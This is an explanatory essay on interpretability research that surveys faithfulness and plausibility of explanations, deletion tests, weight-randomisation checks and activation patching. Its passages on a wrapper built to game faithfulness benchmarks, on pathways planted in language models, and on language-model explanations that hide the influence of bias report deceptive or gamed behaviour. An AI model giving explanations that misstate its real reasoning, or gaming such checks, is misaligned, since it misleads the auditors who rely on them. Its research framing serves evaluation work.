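# Choosing the Goals of Interpretability Before Choosing a Method

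## What people ask for when they ask for interpretability

Interpretability is the effort to understand what a machine-learning model has learned and why it produces the outputs it does. A trained model is a mathematical function with many adjustable values, called parameters. Developers collect many inputs with their correct outputs, such as CT scans labelled by whether they show a tumour, and run a program that adjusts the parameters until the function's outputs match the examples well. Training for the language models behind chatbots begins in much the same way, with a stretch of text as the input and the next word as the correct output. Nobody writes down the resulting rule; "we specify how models learn, but not what they learn," as Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) put it in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field.

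A model's owner can print every parameter and every arithmetic step, which is in one sense a complete explanation, but it is rarely useful. *Explaining Explanations* (Gilpin, Bau and colleagues, 2018) notes that ResNet, a popular design for image classifiers, has about 50 million parameters and performs about ten billion operations to classify a single picture. An explanation that a person can understand has to be far shorter, so it has to leave things out. The paper treats this tension between accuracy and intelligibility as the central difficulty of the field. Researchers still do not agree on what counts as an explanation.

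Explanations of a model's output come in several familiar kinds. Suppose a bank's model turns down a loan application. A *feature attribution* assigns each input feature, such as income or the number of late payments, a number for its contribution to the refusal. A *stand-in model* is a much simpler model fitted to reproduce the original's outputs, either everywhere or, as in the widely used method LIME, only for applications close to this one. A *counterfactual explanation* identifies a change that would have led to approval, such as two fewer late payments. An *explanation by example* lists past applicants whom the model treats as similar. A *free-text explanation* gives reasons in ordinary sentences, written by the model itself or a second model. An *account of internal parts*, which is what *mechanistic interpretability* seeks, describes what particular components inside the model compute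 and how they combine to produce the refusal.

Most explanations of these kinds are *post-hoc*, meaning that they explain a model that was not built to be understood. The alternative is an *interpretable model*, such as a short list of if-then rules, which is built so that people can understand its structure without a separate explanation. Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, prefer interpretable models where they are feasible, but add that nobody knows how to build interpretable versions of large language models and many other modern systems. *GFGE* (2026), a paper that tries to organize the field's vocabulary, treats the interpretability of a model and the explainability of a result as separate capacities, and warns that neither ensures accuracy or any benefit to the user.

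### Lipton's question: interpretable for what?

The usual tests of a model need only its predictions and the right answers. In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) inferred that people who already have the accuracy score and still ask for an interpretation must want something the score leaves out. He argued that this demand arises when the training objective, normally low error on examples like those already collected, does not match what matters once people use the model. For example, a firm that automates hiring wants to choose productive employees ethically and legally, but nobody knows how to write ethics as a function for a training program to maximise. The paper's 2018 revision adds a toy case in which basketballs are the only orange objects in a collection of pictures. An image classifier may learn to label every orange thing a basketball, and it will still score well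 on pictures held back from the same collection.

Lipton complained that papers called their models interpretable, as if this were self-evident, without saying what unmet need the interpretability was meant to serve. He found five motives for interpretability in the literature.

Some people ask for interpretability because they want to trust a model, but they mean different things by trust. If they mean confidence that the model is accurate, an accuracy score is enough and interpretation adds nothing. They might instead mean feeling at ease with the model, or being willing to hand over control to it. For handing over control, it matters which cases the model gets wrong, because people lose nothing if it fails only where they would fail too. Others want to learn about causes. Researchers hope that an association they find inside a model, like the one between smoking and lung cancer, will suggest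 a hypothesis they can test, although the association alone cannot show causation.

Another goal was transfer, or whether a model will keep working when conditions change. Lipton's example is credit scoring, where borrowers can improve their debt ratio by asking for a higher credit limit, which does nothing for their ability to repay. Another was information. A diagnostic model that shows a doctor similar past cases may help the doctor a good deal without revealing anything about how it works. The last was fairness. For example, people want to know whether the risk scores that courts use in deciding whom to detain discriminate by race, and they want some way to contest the scores.

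These motives require different explanations. Similar past cases can inform a doctor but would not settle whether a court's risk score discriminates. A list of influential features might help with the question of discrimination but be of little use to the doctor.

Ten years on, the complaint still describes much of the field. Moshkovitz and colleagues used a language model to answer a fixed set of questions about 617 explainability papers from three leading machine-learning conferences in 2023 and 2024. By the model's count, 77% proposed a new method and 11% gave any formal definition of what explainability should achieve. The team checked 25 of the answers by hand and agreed with 88% of them, so the percentages are approximate, but the gap is too wide for that to matter. They also surveyed 34 researchers and practitioners, who could name more than one goal: 59% wanted to understand patterns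 in data, 59% wanted to enhance trust, 53% wanted to debug a model and 9% mentioned complying with regulations. The sample is small and probably tilted towards people who like these tools, but the answers still cover most of the variety of goals Lipton described.

### The pneumonia model

The standard example of an accurate but unsafe model comes from medicine. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes a mid-1990s project to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat the others as outpatients. Neural networks did best, with an AUC of 0.86 on one dataset against 0.77 for logistic regression, a much simpler method that adds up weighted features. (AUC is the chance that the model gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to a randomly chosen one who survived; guessing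 scores 0.5.) On a second dataset, the lead was only about 0.02.

The project also tried a less accurate system that produced readable rules, and one of its rules was that patients with a history of asthma had a *lower* risk of dying from pneumonia. The records did show this pattern, because asthmatic patients who arrived with pneumonia usually went straight to intensive care, where treatment worked so well that they died less often than other patients. A hospital that used the model to decide whom to admit would have sent some asthmatic patients home without the care that had made such patients appear low-risk.

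An accuracy test on those records could not have caught this, because asthmatics in the test data had also received intensive care, so rating them low risk improved a model's score.

The team assumed that the neural networks had picked up the same pattern, and decided against using them on patients. They could have repaired the asthma problem by removing the asthma feature or retraining without asthmatic patients, but they worried about what else the networks might have learned that nobody could see. Perhaps pregnant women also received aggressive treatment and also looked safe. The team went ahead with logistic regression, which had learned the asthma pattern too, but as a single weight that a person could find and change.

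That worry looks reasonable in hindsight. When Caruana and colleagues later fitted an interpretable model to the records of 14,199 patients from the same project, the asthma pattern appeared again. Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also appeared to lower the risk of death, and they suspect a similar cause. The case is limited as evidence, though. Nobody ran the trial with the neural networks, so the harm avoided was never measured, and the networks' reliance on asthma was inferred from what the rule system had learned. Lipton, who discusses the case under the heading of transfer, stated the intensive-care explanation as fact in 2016 and added "presumably" in the revised version. The case does clearly establish the narrower point that a model can earn a high score because of a pattern that would make it dangerous in use.

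### Incomplete problems and three levels of evidence

Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, gave a more general account of why people need interpretability. They define it as the ability to explain or present a system in terms a human can understand, and they argue that people need it when the formal statement of the problem is *incomplete*. Lipton's mismatch between objectives is one such case, which they illustrate with a clinical system that aims to lower cholesterol but ignores whether patients will stick to the treatment. In other cases, a scientist wants knowledge but cannot completely define it, or an engineer cannot list every situation in which a complex system might fail. A lender's idea of fairness may be too abstract to put into code, or the data may contain a bias that nobody thought to look for. Sometimes both goals are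 clear, such as privacy and accurate prediction, but nobody knows in advance how much of one to give up for the other.

Incompleteness differs from uncertainty. An estimate of a missile's position may be very uncertain, but engineers can quantify the uncertainty and reason with it. If a hospital never asked how past treatment shaped its records, that omission won't show up in any error bar. An explanation can reveal the omission to someone who knows what should be there.

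Many systems therefore need no explanation. Doshi-Velez and Kim mention postal-code sorting, where mistakes matter little, and aircraft collision avoidance, which has been studied and used long enough that people have good reason to rely on it despite its imperfections. They also point out that once researchers had formally defined privacy and some kinds of fairness, they studied both rigorously without interpretability. On this view, people fall back on interpretability when they have requirements they cannot yet define formally.

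Doshi-Velez and Kim describe three levels of evidence that could show whether an explanation helped, ordered by how close each comes to real use.

*Application-grounded* evaluation tests explanations with real users doing the real task. If an explanation is meant to help doctors diagnose a disease, the researcher has doctors use it with patients and checks whether they catch more errors. A demanding baseline is how well the doctors do with explanations written by another person. This kind of evaluation gives the most direct evidence, but it is also the most expensive.

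*Human-grounded* evaluation still uses people but gives them a simplified task. Laypeople might choose the better of two explanations, predict a model's output from an input and an explanation, or identify what change to an input would change the output. These studies are cheaper, allow larger samples, and suit general questions, such as which kinds of explanation people can follow when they have very little time.

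*Functionally grounded* evaluation involves no experiments with people. The researcher picks a formal property, such as how few features a model uses, and shows that a new method scores better on it. Doshi-Velez and Kim think this makes most sense after experiments with people have shown that the property is a good proxy, though they also allow it when a method is immature or when experiments on people would be unethical.

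Few studies test explanations on people. Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025), in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, found 18,254 papers on explainable or interpretable AI in a large database. Only 253 had terms such as "user evaluation" or "human experiment" in the title or abstract, and 128 of those, or 0.7% of the total, had tested anything on people. The search will have missed studies described in other terms, but Suh and colleagues point out that even a tenfold undercount would leave the share at 7%. Moshkovitz and colleagues, who used a much narrower selection, found user studies in 11% of the conference papers they reviewed, while 56% of the same papers claimed to test whether explanations were faithful to the model.

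### Four desiderata, four kinds of thing

Here, a *purpose* is the decision or task that someone needs an explanation for. A *desideratum* (plural *desiderata*) is a property or effect that an explanation or model must have, given that purpose. Four desiderata come up often.

*Faithfulness* is how accurately an explanation reflects how the model reaches its output. *Plausibility* is how convincing the explanation seems to people, whether or not it is faithful. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) separated the two because most papers did not say which one they were after, and some conflated them. *Simulatability* is how well someone can predict the model's output, either by working through the model or by using an explanation of it. *Evaluating Explainable AI* (Hase and Bansal, 2020) measured it as the change in people's prediction accuracy after they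 saw explanations. *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Jacovi, Marasović and colleagues, 2020) defines *trust* as a person's belief that a model will keep to a particular commitment, together with a willingness to be exposed to the consequences if it does not.

People often list faithfulness, plausibility, simulatability and trust together, but they are different kinds of thing. Faithfulness is a relation between an explanation and a model, and it doesn't depend on whether anyone reads the explanation. Plausibility is a relation between an explanation and a reader, who can judge it without seeing the model. Simulatability is a score on a prediction test, so it depends on who takes the test and which inputs the tester picks. Trust is a state of a person, and may come from a good track record without any explanation.

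So "interpretable" does not refer to a single goal, and measuring "interpretability" in general more precisely would not provide one. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) similarly concludes that no single explanation of a neural network is the correct one, and that the right kind of description depends on what the description is for.

The asthma rule shows that an explanation can satisfy some of the four goals without satisfying the others. It was perfectly faithful, since the rule was part of the model it described, but it was implausible to anyone who knew about asthma. It made one thing about the model easy to predict, which was whether a history of asthma would raise or lower the risk score. Its most useful effect was to lower the team's trust in that model and in the more accurate neural networks as well.

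## Faithfulness to the model

Someone has to check a post-hoc explanation because, unlike the asthma rule, it is not part of the model and can misdescribe it. Jacovi and Goldberg define faithfulness as how accurately an explanation reflects the model's "true reasoning process", but they admit that nobody has a standard account of what such a process is or how to compare two of them. Researchers had instead tested for properties they thought a good explanation should have. Jacovi and Goldberg found three assumptions behind those tests.

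The *model assumption* is that two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way. If that is true, a method that explains two identically behaving models differently is unfaithful, and so is a stand-in model whose predictions differ from the original's. The *prediction assumption* is that a single model makes similar decisions on similar inputs if and only if its reasoning is similar, so the explanations should be similar too. The *linearity assumption* is that some parts of the input matter more than others and that each part contributes independently. Researchers rely on it when they delete a highlighted word to see whether it mattered.

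All three assumptions are doubtful. Two programs can sort a list by different procedures and always return the same result. In the phrase "not good", neither word contributes independently of the other. Jacovi and Goldberg wanted to make the assumptions explicit so that people could argue about them, and they don't necessarily endorse the third.

They are firmer about what cannot count as evidence of faithfulness, and rule out both people's opinions of an explanation and better decisions by the people who use it. Anyone who knew the model well enough to judge an explanation would not need one. To show that decisions can improve without faithfulness, they imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would find the punctuation less convincing and make better decisions, even though the highlights have nothing to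 do with how the model works.

Jacovi and Goldberg also argue against treating faithfulness as all or nothing. An explanation leaves things out, so it will differ from what the model does on some inputs. Critics can therefore find a counterexample to any method, and by 2020 they had found many. It is more useful to ask whether a method is faithful *enough* for a given use. It might be good enough for classifying film reviews but not for answering questions, or for some regions of inputs but not others. Jacovi and Goldberg left how to measure these degrees to later work. The common tests each produce a number, but the numbers measure different things.

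### Fitting a stand-in model

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME, the local stand-in method. Suppose a classifier decides that a message from an online forum is about atheism rather than Christianity. LIME makes thousands of copies of the message with random words deleted and runs the classifier on each. It then looks for a weighted sum of a few words that reproduces the classifier's outputs, counting copies more heavily the closer they are to the original. Formally, it chooses the stand-in *g* that minimises

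L(f, g) + Ω(g), where L(f, g) = Σ π(z) · (f(z) − g(z))²

Here *f* is the original model, *z* is an altered copy of the original message, and π(z) is a weight that shrinks as *z* gets further from that message. L is the fidelity loss, which is small when the stand-in's outputs match the model's. Ω penalizes complexity, and for text it is zero up to a fixed number of words and infinite beyond that.

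The classifier was right on 94% of the held-out forum messages. LIME showed that it relied on words such as "Posting", "Host" and "Re". "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those were in the atheism class, so the classifier had mostly learned about message headers rather than religion.

Ribeiro and colleagues describe two ways the method can fail. First, the features used in the explanation may be too limited to describe the model's behavior. For example, if a model labels sepia-toned photographs "retro", a list of image patches can't explain the label, because the tone is in every patch. Second, the model may behave so irregularly, even close to the input, that no weighted sum fits it. The fidelity loss gives some indication of this second problem.

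Fidelity, the degree to which a stand-in's outputs match the model's, doesn't show whether the stand-in reaches those outputs for the right reasons. *Local Interpretations for Explainable Natural Language Processing* (Luo, Ivison and colleagues, 2021) therefore treats fidelity as a narrower form of faithfulness. Inferring faithfulness from fidelity requires the model assumption, which is that whatever predicts like the model also reasons like it.

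### Deleting the cited words

A more direct test is to remove what the explanation cites and see whether the model cares. DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, a benchmark for language models that highlight the text behind their answers, proposed two scores:

- comprehensiveness = confidence on the full text − confidence with the highlighted words deleted
- sufficiency = confidence on the full text − confidence on the highlighted words alone

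Confidence means the probability the model gives to its original answer. A faithful explanation should have high comprehensiveness and, despite the name, low sufficiency. Suppose a model is 0.7 confident that "I like this movie. The acting is great." is a positive review. If its confidence falls to 0.4 without the highlighted words, comprehensiveness is the drop of 0.3. If its confidence falls to 0.65 with only the highlighted words, sufficiency is the drop of 0.05. For a method that ranks every word, DeYoung and colleagues repeat the calculation with the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of words and average the results. They also score a random ranking for comparison.

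On film reviews, comprehensiveness was 0.19 for LIME's ranking, 0.13 for a ranking by attention weights (the numbers that control how much a language model draws on each word), and 0.06 for a random ranking. The attention ranking agreed better than LIME's with the words that people had marked as evidence, even though it was less faithful by this measure.

The two scores can also disagree. If a review contains both "superb" and "excellent", highlighting only "superb" may give perfect sufficiency but almost no comprehensiveness, because the model can still make the same prediction from "excellent" when "superb" is removed. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) starts from the conflict between these two criteria and a third, *infidelity*, which measures how well the attribution numbers predict changes in the model's output. *Local Additive Feature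 Attribution* (2026) also describes the field's measures of faithfulness as not equivalent.

A worse problem is that a review with half its words missing does not look like a review. Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021) give an extreme case in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*. A model is trained to judge single words as positive or negative, and the researcher tests the importance of a word by replacing it with a mask symbol. The model never saw this symbol when it was trained for the task, so its response depends on things like the random numbers it started from. Every importance score is a comparison with that arbitrary response.

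Hase and colleagues argue that, for a given trained model, deleting part of the input does cause the fall in confidence. They therefore reject an earlier objection that nobody could tell whether confidence fell because information was missing or because the input was strange. They object instead that people expect an importance score to reflect what the model learned from data, while here it partly reflects accidents. They suggest training the model on randomly masked copies of its examples as well as the originals, which lowered accuracy by an average of 0.7 points over six datasets. This is a good remedy for a developer who has yet to train the model, but an auditor who receives a finished model can't use it, because retraining would produce a different model.

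Deletion scores are also easy to inflate. In *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks*, Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues (2023) added a wrapper to a film-review classifier. The wrapper detects whether a review has had words deleted. Normal reviews go to the original classifier, so their predictions and explanations stay the same. For a review with its highlighted words deleted, the wrapper reports zero confidence in the original answer. This raised the comprehensiveness of attention highlights from 0.18 to 0.89. Even random highlights reached 0.65, above the 0.38 that LIME scored without the wrapper. The trick takes deliberate effort, so it doesn't show that ordinary published scores are this inflated, but it does make the scores a poor target for a vendor who would gain from a high one.

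### Randomising the weights

Many methods for explaining neural networks will produce an explanation even when there is nothing to find. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* takes its title from a similar problem in a 2009 study, in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and found brain regions that seemed to respond to the people's emotions. They had tested many regions without correcting for the false positives that so many tests produce by chance.

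*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018) introduced a simple test of faithfulness. A saliency map is a feature attribution for an image. It shades the pixels that supposedly mattered to the model's output. The researcher makes a map for the trained model, then compares it with a map made after replacing the model's weights with random numbers. Everything the model learned is in its weights, so a map that barely changes cannot be showing what the model learned. For a model that computes w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, an explanation that reports w₁ and w₂ passes because changing the weights changes the explanation. Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM failed the test despite having done well on other measures, according to *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024). A variant of the test compares the trained model's map with the map for a model trained on shuffled labels.

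Passing shows only that the explanation depends on the weights somehow. It could still depend on them in a misleading way.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* turns the check into a statistical test. The researcher applies the same method to several randomised copies of the model and counts how many score at least as well as the real one. The p-value is that count plus one, divided by the number of copies plus one, so 20 copies are enough to get below 0.05. One experiment used *probes*, which are simple classifiers trained to predict a fact from a model's internal state. Here the fact was whether a film review was positive, and the model was BERT, an older language model. The probes beat guessing at every layer, but none significantly beat probes trained on 100 randomised copies.

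Much of the information about sentiment is already in the words of the review, and some of it remains after passing through random layers, so the result doesn't mean BERT has no information about sentiment. The control separates what the model adds from what was already in the text. It can also support a finding, as when probes for the latitude and longitude of places did clearly better on the last layers of a small trained model than on copies with randomised layers.

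Sparse autoencoders have done less well on such controls. They represent a model's internal state as a combination of a few "features" drawn from a large set, and a second language model often labels the features. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, found that in many settings the automatic scores for how well the labels fit were similar for trained and random language models. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the language model unchanged and fixed parts of the autoencoder at random values. These partly random autoencoders scored 0.87 for interpretability, compared with 0.90 for fully trained ones, and 0.73 compared with 0.72 when the researchers used the features to edit the model's behaviour.

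*SAEBench* (2025) also compared a trained language model with a random one. Most of its measures that use known labels clearly separated the two, but the automatic labelling scores differed only slightly. The random model scored higher on one measure. It would be sensible to run this control on a score before relying on it.

### Changing an internal state

The tests so far alter the input or scramble the whole model. *Activation patching* changes one part of the computation. *When Models Decide and When They Bind* (2026) sets out the usual procedure. A researcher picks a clean prompt, such as "The king from Paris said that", after which the model expects "he", and a corrupted one that has "queen" instead. The researcher runs both, saves the internal values from the clean run, then runs the corrupted prompt again with some of the saved values pasted in. If the model now expects "he", the pasted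 part carried the relevant information. The usual score is

faithfulness = (patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted)

where each term is the model's score for the clean answer. If "he" scores 5 on the clean prompt, 1 on the corrupted prompt and 4 after patching, faithfulness is 3/4.

Patching has a similar problem to the missing-words problem. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) showed in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* that common interventions often push a model into internal states it never reaches by itself. Their simplest case is a model whose normal states fill a disc. Combining the horizontal coordinate of one point on the edge with the vertical coordinate of another can produce a state 1.4 times as far from the centre as the edge is. Such a state is harmless if the later layers ignore the difference, but it can also activate a pathway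 that the model never normally uses, which then produces the answer the researcher hoped for.

Researchers normally can't tell which has happened, because they don't know the true mechanism. Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, avoided this problem by planting hidden pathways in four language models with 124 million to 7 billion parameters. The pathways are inactive on every test prompt, so the models behave as before, and switching them off shows which interventions depended on them. Measuring how far the altered state lies from normal ones, the obvious safeguard, did worse than guessing on the he-or-she task. Methods that search for the most effective intervention were especially likely to find the planted pathways. When the pathways drove individual units outside their normal range, 81% to 100% of one such method's successes on that task relied mainly on them.

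How often this happens in ordinary models matters more. In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, Liu and Chen found signs of it in at most 0.8% of successful interventions. In the newer Qwen2.5-7B, about 30% of successes on a grammar task looked suspicious, but only when they barred the search from the most likely genuine route. Their detector looks for units outside their normal range and often misses pathways in which every unit stays within it. The low figures therefore suggest that failures with out-of-range units are rare, but they are little evidence about how common the other kind is.

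### Checking the tests

Planting a known answer can also show whether a faithfulness test works. Comprehensiveness and sufficiency have some support of this kind. *Don't Go Breaking My LLM* (2026) still uses them because an earlier comparison with four other measures found that they favoured more faithful explanations and took little compute. But that comparison used random scores as its unfaithful explanations, so it showed only that the measures can distinguish an attribution from noise.

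Explanations written in sentences need a harder test than a comparison with random text, which is too easy to tell from a real explanation. In *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics*, Zaman and Srivastava (2025) edited language models to encode different false facts. One model encodes Berlin as the capital of France, and another encodes London. Both answer "No" when asked whether Paris is the capital, but for different reasons, so each model's explanation is unfaithful to the other. A good test should score a model's own explanation higher than the other model's. They tried seven tests on two models and four kinds of task, and all seven often did no better than chance. Tests that gave a graded score did better than those that gave a yes or no, which fits Jacovi and Goldberg's view that faithfulness is a matter of degree.

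The main experiments introduced the false belief through the prompt. A model may not fully adopt a belief introduced this way, so the known answers are less certain than Liu and Chen's. Even so, a high faithfulness score for a written explanation is currently weak evidence that the explanation is faithful.

### Faithful to what?

A researcher can run any of these tests correctly and still answer the wrong question. In *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) ask researchers to first name the *estimand*, the exact quantity that would answer their question. They use the computer scientist Judea Pearl's ladder of three questions and illustrate it with a language model that refuses harmful requests. A *jailbreak* is a prompt that gets such a model to comply anyway.

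| Question | Evidence | What it supports | What it does not support |
|---|---|---|---|
| What correlates with refusal? | A layer's internal state predicts whether the model will refuse | Someone can read refusal off this layer | This layer computes refusal |
| What changes refusal? | Replacing the state changes how often the model refuses | Intervening here changes refusal under the tested conditions | This is *the* refusal mechanism, or the effect will hold for new jailbreaks |
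| What would have changed it in this case? | For one successful jailbreak, a replacement state that would have led to refusal | This change would have caused refusal on this prompt | The same change would work on other prompts |

The first kind of evidence is weak because something earlier in the model might influence both the layer and the refusal, in which case changing the layer would not affect the refusal. The second kind rules that out. If patching a component causes a refusal, the component is *sufficient* to cause one, but it may not be *necessary*, because other components might cause one too.

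For the third question, according to Joshi and colleagues, it is still unclear when patching gives the right answer about a single case, because the answer depends on what else the researcher holds fixed. Researchers do seem to have an advantage over doctors, since they can run a model on the same prompt as often as they like, while a doctor cannot treat the same patient twice.

A pilot study of 186 claims from 50 papers found that about half could be read as stronger than the method supported. A typical example is describing a patching result as "the circuit" for a behaviour. The study inferred the strength of each claim from verbs such as "encodes" and "mediates", which some researchers use loosely, so the figure reflects ambiguous wording as much as overclaiming.

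*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* proposes that a study define an "interpretability task" by stating three things: the questions about the model that an explanation has to answer and how much each counts, the class of candidate explanations, and the measure of error. The best explanation is then the candidate with the lowest average error over those questions.

A small example shows why the choice matters. A model receives a 0 or a 1, copies it to two internal parts, A and B, and outputs 1 if either part is 1. The candidate explanations are that the output depends on A, on B, on both, or on neither. If researchers only ask what the model outputs for each input when they switch off everything the explanation leaves out, then "A", "B" and "both" all predict the output perfectly. Preferring the simplest explanation doesn't help, since "A" and "B" are equally simple. Researchers can also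 ask what happens when they force A to 1 while the input is 0. The model outputs 1, but the explanation "B" predicts 0. Forcing B to 1 instead rules out "A" in the same way, which leaves only "both".

A test can give three incompatible explanations a perfect score, and only further questions can distinguish them. In a large network, nobody knows in advance which questions will do this. The paper recommends reporting all the surviving explanations instead of picking one.

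It also warns that the right questions, candidates and error measure depend on the purpose of the research. Once these are fixed, which candidate does best is a matter of fact. A researcher could still choose all three so that a favourite explanation does best. The framework doesn't prevent this. It only requires researchers to state their choices, so that readers can see, for instance, that the list of candidates was short.

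### Who needs faithfulness, and what to build

Faithfulness matters most in audits. Jacovi and Goldberg give the example of a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation that the judge takes to be the model's real reasoning. If the explanation is convincing but misrepresents that reasoning, the judge may be worse off than with no explanation. Explanations written by language models can be unfaithful in this way. In *Walk the Talk?*, Matton (2025) used a second language model to rewrite questions, changing one concept at a time, and compared the concepts that changed a model's answers with the concepts that its explanations implied were influential. On a task about social bias, some explanations hid the influence of bias. Using realistic rewrites also avoids much of the trouble caused by deleting words.

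Debugging needs faithfulness too, but a developer can tolerate a rougher explanation than an auditor can. If LIME attributes a prediction to the word "Posting", the developer can remove message headers, retrain, and see whether the problem goes away. If it doesn't, the developer has lost an afternoon. Scientific claims about how a model works have no such check. They concern what happens inside the model, so faithfulness to its outputs is not enough. These claims need interventions, controls with randomised models, and some attempt to rule out rival explanations.

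When faithfulness is the priority, it may make sense to build the explanation into the model. In one such design, the first part of the model selects some words from the input, and the second part sees only those words and makes the prediction. DeYoung and colleagues treat such models as faithful by construction and do not run deletion tests on them. The design guarantees that the second part saw only the selected words, but it doesn't explain why the first part chose them. Hsia and colleagues point out that when developers train the two parts together, the first could learn to pass on a full stop for every positive review and a comma for every negative one. The highlighted punctuation would be exactly what the second part used, but it wouldn't show what in the review led to the prediction.

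Jacovi and Goldberg therefore want models with built-in explanations to face the same tests as any others. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) makes this easier by defining faithfulness relative to a stated set of interventions and a tolerance. The explanation must predict the effect of each intervention to within the tolerance, and training must have prepared the model for the states those interventions produce. An auditor who commissions such a model can then specify which changes its explanations must predict, and how closely.

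## Plausibility to people

An explanation is plausible if it convinces people, even if it is not true of the model. For example, if a bank's model rejects a loan application, an explanation that cites late payments is plausible whether or not the model used them.

### Measuring plausibility

One common method compares an explanation with reasons that people gave. For the ERASER benchmark, people marked the passages in each text that supported the right answer. DeYoung and colleagues score a model's highlights by how far they overlap with those passages:

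overlap = words in both / words in either

Suppose a person marks "The acting is great" in a film review and the model highlights "acting is great". They share three of the four words highlighted in total, so the overlap is 0.75. Anything above 0.5 counts as a match. If the model highlights only "great", the overlap is 0.25 and there is no match, although "great" is arguably the best evidence in the sentence. DeYoung and colleagues therefore also report a softer score, F1, that gives credit word by word and is 0.4 for "great" alone.

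People don't entirely agree about the evidence either. On six datasets, agreement between annotators averaged between 0.62 and 0.85, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Agreement was fairly high, but these were mostly tasks where a reader can point to the relevant sentence. Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026), in *From Plausible to Actionable*, give hate speech as a harder case. Annotators with different backgrounds may label the same post differently and for different reasons, so comparing a model's explanation with one person's reasons penalises other reasonable answers.

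The other common method is to ask readers for ratings. Wood-Doughty, Cachola and Dredze (2021), in *Faithful and Plausible Explanations of Medical Code Predictions*, describe a study of models that assign billing codes to hospital records. A clinician read 14-word snippets that four methods had picked out to explain a code, and rated each as informative or not. Wood-Doughty and colleagues then tested their own method, which uses a stand-in model to explain a neural network, and had a classifier rate the snippets in place of the clinician. The stand-in's snippets scored 65 out of 99, against 48 for the network's own highlights. This kind of rating measures only whether a snippet looks like a good reason for the code, so the scores don't show which snippets better describe the network.

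Ratings also depend on the rater. Herrewijnen and colleagues point out that an explanation using medical terminology may convince a layperson even when a doctor would spot faulty reasoning or invented facts in it.

### Reasons the model never used

Some systems have a separate component that writes explanations, trained on reasons that people wrote. Suppose researchers want to explain a classifier that labels film reviews as positive or negative. They ask people to write a sentence explaining why each review is positive or negative, and train a text generator to produce similar sentences. If the classifier has actually learned to count exclamation marks, the generator will still write that the reviewer praises the acting, because that is what people write about such reviews. Its explanations will overlap well with human reasons and get good ratings, but its training had nothing to do with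 how the classifier works, so they could be faithful only by luck. As Jacovi and Goldberg put it, such a system has no guarantee of faithfulness.

They say a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case for the judge in their reoffending example. A bizarre explanation would at least make the judge suspicious, and a judge with no explanation would be aware that the model's reasons were unknown.

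An accurate explanation can also get a low plausibility score. In *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics*, Wang and Wang (2022) trained a linear model to recognise handwritten digits. Its explanation gives each pixel's exact contribution to the score for a digit. The explanation passed a popular test 100% of the time. The test checks whether the pixel with the largest contribution lies inside a box drawn around the digit. Wang and Wang then changed the weights on the top left pixel so that it added the same large amount to every digit's score. The model's choices did not change, so its accuracy stayed at 79.51%, but the top left pixel now had the largest contribution and the pass rate fell to 0%.

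One could object that the corner pixel has no effect on which digit the model chooses, so a better explanation would leave it out. This objection doesn't apply to the other example, an edge detector, which would score well even though it outlines the objects in a picture without using the model.

There is some evidence that plausibility and faithfulness are related. *Towards Faithful Natural Language Explanations* (2024) had GPT-4o rate the plausibility of explanations on two datasets and found that the ratings correlated positively with a measure of faithfulness. But the comparison covered only a few models, and larger models tended to do better on both. The correlation doesn't help someone decide which of a single model's explanations to believe.

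### When plausibility is the right goal

Agarwal, Tanneru and Lakkaraju (2024), in *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility*, argue that whether to favour faithful or plausible explanations depends on the use. Suppose a student asks a language model for the value of 5!. The model may have memorised the answer, but a faithful report of this would teach the student nothing. The plausible explanation, 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 120, would be more useful to the student.

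Agarwal and colleagues imagine a model that predicts a patient's risk of epilepsy. Its stated reasons are white blood cell counts and serotonin levels, but its predictions actually depend on the day of the week of the appointment. A doctor who finds the stated reasons sensible may accept a prediction that has no medical basis.

I would qualify the teaching example. An explanation for students has to be correct as well as plausible to them. Students often can't yet tell a good derivation from a bad one, so a teacher is a better judge of whether it is correct.

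The same reasoning applies to some uses in medicine. Herrewijnen and colleagues suggest having a language model set out the evidence for and against each possible diagnosis and leaving the decision to the doctor. The doctor can check that evidence against the patient's records, so how the model came up with it matters much less. The researchers also suggest using language models to put technical explanations into plain words. The model may add or drop causal claims, so someone has to check the new wording against the original.

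Experts can also check a model by judging whether its explanation is plausible, if the explanation is faithful. In *Towards a Unified Framework for Evaluating Explanations*, Pinto and Paquette (2024), who work on educational software, treat a faithful but implausible explanation as evidence of a problem with the model, such as a pattern it learned from noise. For example, a model might rate a student as disengaged because the student did well on a problem. The asthma rule was valuable because its implausibility pointed to a problem with the model, and a method designed to produce sensible-sounding explanations might have hidden it. A mismatch can also mean that the experts are wrong, so it is a reason to investigate rather than proof of a fault.

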